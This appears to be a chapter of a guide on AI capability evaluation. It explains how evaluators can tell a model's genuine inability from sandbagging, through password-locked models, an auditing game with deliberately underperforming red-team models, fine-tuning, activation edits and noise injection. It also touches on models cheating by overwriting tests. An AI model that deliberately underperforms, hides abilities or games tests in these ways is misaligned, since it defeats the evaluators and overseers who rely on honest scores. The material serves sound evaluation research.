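Until someone has done the reruns, the most accurate way to report the results is to give two scores, one counting cheating as failure and one counting it as success, along with the share of runs that involved cheating. CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. The choice of rule hardly matters when 0.3% of runs involve cheating, but when 30% do, using only one rule hides most of the uncertainty.

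A range of possible scores is often enough for a decision. If the developer in the earlier example had set its limit at 75% instead of 50%, every score from 40% to 70% would fall below it, and the developer would not need to redo the runs in which the model cheated. It does need the reruns with a limit of 50%, because that falls inside the range. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol run from about 11 hours to more than 270. Almost any limit a developer might plausibly set would fall inside that range, so the results would not show whether the model exceeds it.

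## Telling inability from deliberate underperformance

A model that fails most of a hacking test may lack the skill. Or it may have the skill but not show it, because the prompt was poor or the model misunderstood the answer format. It may also be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The same three explanations are possible when a model gets a high score by exploiting a shortcut.

The difference matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities. If the model lacks the skill, its developer can reasonably release it with lighter safeguards. If the model has the skill but the testers failed to bring it out, a user may do so after release by writing a better prompt or training the model a little more. If the model is sandbagging, it may use the skill when nobody is testing it, and its scores on other tests become suspect too.

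Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* also distinguishes hiding an ability from deliberately failing to learn one. A model that never learned to hack can't use hacking against anyone, so hidden abilities are the main concern in dangerous-capability tests.

Developers already use fine-tuning to look for capabilities that prompting misses. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether adversarial fine-tuning could bring its open model gpt-oss-120b up to the company's "High" thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber risk.

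### Password-locked models

To test whether training reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One of these models wrote good code with the password and, without it, wrote poor code in imitation of Pythia-1B, a small model.

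They say a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well, and *exhibits* it if it actually performs well. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself. For translating French words, "imitate a professional translator" is reasonable, but a prompt containing a French–English dictionary is not.

Greenblatt and colleagues then trained the locked models on demonstrations of good answers, without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice knowledge test took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole solution. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

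The demonstrations had to be good, though. Training the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, often left its accuracy far below what it achieved with the password. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the coding ability, but worked much less well on maths when the model's answers without the password were almost never right.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) give one reason why a single example can have a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One demonstration can show which kind of answer the user wants without teaching any arithmetic. If eight rules are possible and the example fits only one, it removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the rule.

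They also propose a measure of how much a model learned from its training data:

excess description length = sum over training examples of (loss just before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

In an invented example, two models start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.5. One already has the skill, and its loss drops to 0.5 after the first example, so its total loss above that final level is 1.5 bits. The other has to learn the skill, and its loss falls steadily over 100 examples, for a total of about 75 bits. The second model needed 50 times as much information to reach the same final score.

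Some shortcuts are also very quick to learn, so a small total does not prove that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues add that learning the answer format can cause rapid early improvement, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their results are theoretical and based on simplified models of learning.

Sometimes even poor examples can bring out a hidden ability. In *Hypotheses for what is going on*, Fabien Roger describes training a locked maths model for 200 steps on two answers from a weak model, which raised the locked model's score. Two poor answers could hardly have taught it the maths, so the ability was probably there already. Roger has no full explanation, and the effect appears only for some models and tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues judged the effect too small to explain their main results.

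Password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock because the locking trained them to do the task well whenever they saw the password. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. A password-locked model also follows a trained rule about when to answer badly, and may not understand that it is underperforming.

### An auditing game

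Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could tell sandbagging from inability. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

| Model | Sandbagging? | What the red team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | On most tests | Trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless it saw a password |
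| Oak | Only on hacking challenges | Trained the same model to imitate the smaller one on these challenges, and to overuse double negatives |
| Baobab | No | Trained a different model to overuse double negatives |
| Maple | No | Trained a model to switch occasionally into Greek, Chinese or Arabic |
| Yew | No | Padded Llama 3.1 8B with 300 layers that do nothing, so that it looked like a large model |

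The blue team could compare these models with an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be honest. At first, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified only one model, Oak, correctly. It suspected all three honest models and thought Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

The model Yew shows how easily inability can be mistaken for sandbagging. Yew was doing as well as it could, but the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

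The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, and this time it was allowed to train the models. For each test it tried, it trained the model being tested up to 64 times on one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a question. This exposed Cedar and made the team less suspicious of Maple, but the team now wrongly cleared Oak, so it judged two of the five models correctly. It had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, or to train Yew at all.

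### Gains in sandbagging and honest models

After the game, Taylor and colleagues completed the missing runs. The table shows accuracy before and after training on one demonstration. It includes every case of sandbagging by at least five points and some of the largest gains by honest models.

| Model and test | Before | After | With password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 92% | 90% |
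| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar, science | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab, science | 55% | 65% | – |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | – |
| Maple, tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | – |
| Yew, science | 26% | 35% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 61% | 71% | – |

One demonstration fully restored the hidden performance in every case of sandbagging. This is encouraging for developers who want to know how capable a model is.

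The method works much less well for catching sandbaggers, because honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions and 70 at tic-tac-toe, where Cedar gained 41. The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how much ability a model was hiding. Oak gained 36 points on the hacking challenges, but the password had raised its score by only 13.

Some gains may be partly due to chance. The researchers tested each model at several points in training and kept the best result, which favours lucky scores.

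The full results, which cover 21 combinations of model and test, give a rough estimate of how strongly a gain from training suggests sandbagging. The model was sandbagging by at least five points in five combinations, and it gained at least 10 points from training in all five. It also gained that much in three of the other 16, or 19%. By the Bayesian calculation in the first section, a gain of at least 10 points would then multiply the odds of sandbagging by 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5. An evaluator who initially put the probability of sandbagging at 10% would raise it to 37%.

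Two of the three false alarms came from tic-tac-toe. Without that game, the false-alarm rate would be one in 14, and the same evaluator would end at 61%. These figures come from very few models and depend on the cut-off, since two more of the 16 gained nine points. But they suggest that one badly chosen test caused much of the false-alarm problem.

For many decisions, the evaluator may not need to know why a model scored poorly. If a little training makes a model dangerous, it needs safeguards whether it was sandbagging or just badly prompted. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend routinely training models on the tests themselves as a precaution. This works only if the gain from training reflects the dangerous skill, which may not have been the case for tic-tac-toe.

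### When a demonstration teaches a shortcut

The tic-tac-toe opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration, without knowing any strategy.

Before the blue team could train the models, it put a successful game in Maple's prompt, and Maple's success rate rose from about 5% to 48%. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but Maple was not deliberately underperforming. Part of the gain came from the example showing Maple how to enter its moves correctly, and copying the moves could explain much of the rest.

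Training or prompting a model with a demonstration can introduce a new shortcut. As with inoculation by fine-tuning, a higher score afterwards could come from a skill the model already had, a skill it has just learned or a pattern in the examples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that supervised training and reinforcement learning might each add new behaviour, so neither is always elicitation.

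Answer format can cause a milder version of this problem. Oak often failed hacking challenges because it wrote its commands in a format that the test software could not read. A demonstration shows the correct format, so it could help an honest model that made the same mistake just as much. The red team thought that test software that accepted more formats might remove the gap between Oak's scores with and without the password.

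### When a blocked shortcut looks like a hidden ability

A habit of taking shortcuts could cause the opposite confusion. This is an inference, since none of the five models in the final game had such a habit.

Suppose a coding model passes 95% of tasks when it can overwrite the tests and 15% when it can't. A password-locked model might score 95% with its password and 15% without it. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the coding model was deliberately underperforming, although the 95% measured its ability to overwrite tests and the 15% might be the best it can do.

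The habit of looking for shortcuts could also lower the model's honest score. If the model keeps looking for a way to overwrite the tests, it may run out of time to write the code. Suppose a few demonstrations of ordinary programming then raise its score from 15% to 40%. If the demonstrations taught it nothing new, the model already had the ability to score 40%, and the 15% understated that ability even though the model was not deliberately underperforming.

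Transcripts might help, because they would probably show failed attempts at the shortcut if the model had this habit. It would also help to test a copy from before the model learned the shortcut, if the developer has kept one. A score of 40% from that copy would suggest that the later model's problem was the habit or some loss of skill, and a score of 15% would suggest that the demonstrations had taught the later model something.

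In a direct experiment, researchers would train one copy of a model to rely on a loophole and another to perform well only when given a password. They could then close the loophole, withhold the password and compare how the two copies respond to the same demonstrations.

### Checking where a gain came from

An evaluator can check whether a gain is a recovered ability by testing the model without the shortcut. In tic-tac-toe, a model couldn't win by copying one game if its opponent varied its moves. The blue team used only the fixed opponent, so nobody knows how much of Baobab's 70-point gain would have survived against a varied one. The general method has also worked for BERT, where training on one kind of sentence and testing on another helped to separate grammar from a new shortcut.

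Another check is to test on tasks unlike the demonstrations, which Taylor and colleagues did. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score to 100%. The science transcript contained no tic-tac-toe moves to copy, which makes it much more likely that Cedar recovered an existing ability. By contrast, training Cedar on a tic-tac-toe game did not significantly improve its other scores, which is what one would expect if it had mainly learned the moves.

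The check can wrongly flag an honest model and miss one that is sandbagging. One coding demonstration raised the reasoning score of the honest Llama 3.1 8B by about 10 points. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, because Oak was sandbagging only on hacking. New tasks that need the same skill but look different, such as another kind of hacking challenge, would probably work better, but this was not tested in the game.

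The evaluator can also give the same training to a comparison model known to lack the skill. If that model improves as much as the suspected one, the demonstrations are probably teaching something. Kirichenko and colleagues used a similar control when they trained bird classifiers from scratch on the images they had used for retraining.

The blue team's comparison model was Llama 3.1 8B, which was known to be honest but was not known to lack every skill. On the science questions it gained 6 points. Subtracting that from the other models' gains leaves 11 points for Cedar, 4 for Baobab and 3 for Yew, which is the right order. At tic-tac-toe, the comparison model already won or drew 97% of its games, so it could gain only 3 points. Subtracting those 3 points leaves 38 for Cedar and 67 for Baobab, which makes Baobab, the honest model, look much more suspicious than Cedar, the sandbagger.

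A comparison model therefore has to start with a low score. It should also be similar to the suspected model in its general ability to follow examples, because a much weaker model might fail to learn even the shortcut. Such a comparison model may be hard to find for a new frontier model. No experiment has yet combined all three checks on sandbagging models, so the joint error rate of the checks is unknown.

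### Recovering ability without retraining

Training a model on demonstrations risks teaching it the answers they contain. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a method that avoids this risk by instead altering the model's internal activity while it answers.

Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Le and colleagues average these lists over honest answers and over sandbagged ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, which they scale to length one. They then move the model along that direction to the average honest position, t:

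new h = h − (h · v)v + tv

The middle term removes the model's current position along v, and the last term adds the honest position. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the honest position was 68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the model about 60% of the way to the honest position, then rose sharply. Moving it only to zero recovered 26% of the hidden performance. This may explain why some earlier attempts to steer locked models failed.

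Le and colleagues applied the full edit at a few well-chosen layers in eleven password-locked models and recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap, about as much as fine-tuning did. Using a random direction instead recovered none of it. The method also worked on models that had learned through reinforcement learning to answer wrongly when a prompt looked like a test. It failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose training scrambles their internal activity again at each step.

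This is stronger evidence of an existing ability than a gain from fine-tuning, because the edit is the same for every question and can't contain the answers. But it requires a few examples of the model behaving honestly, which the researchers could get by using the password. An evaluator who doesn't know what triggers the good behaviour may have no such examples. Directions found for one way of inducing sandbagging also didn't work for others. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its internal edits require access to the model's weights, and anyone with that access could fine-tune the model instead.

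In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied four models instructed to answer wrongly. They compared which attention heads (small components that move information between words) were active together in honest and sandbagged answers. Switching off the heads with the most weakened connections recovered more of the lost accuracy than switching off random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The size of the recovery varied between models.

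Adding random noise to a model's weights has had more mixed results. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* presents improvement under noise as a reliable sign of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found that noise raised the best score by an average of 9% on tasks where models were sandbagging, but also by 4% where they performed well, and the results overlapped too much to separate the two cases. Le and colleagues found that the method failed on all eleven of their locked models.

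### When the score stays low

If training on good demonstrations does not improve a model's performance, inability becomes a more likely explanation. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that is trained on a grandmaster's chess moves. If it still plays worse than the grandmaster, its ability before training was probably below that level too. A model that plays as well as the grandmaster may have been even better before training, because this test can't measure ability above the level of the demonstrations.

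This reasoning assumes that the model could succeed by imitating the demonstrations. A model that hacks well by its own methods might do badly when it copies a person's, so failure after training on human examples would not prove that it can't hack. A model might also resist training meant to bring out an ability. The evidence of inability is therefore stronger when several kinds of demonstration fail, and when the same training works on a comparable model known to have a hidden version of the skill.
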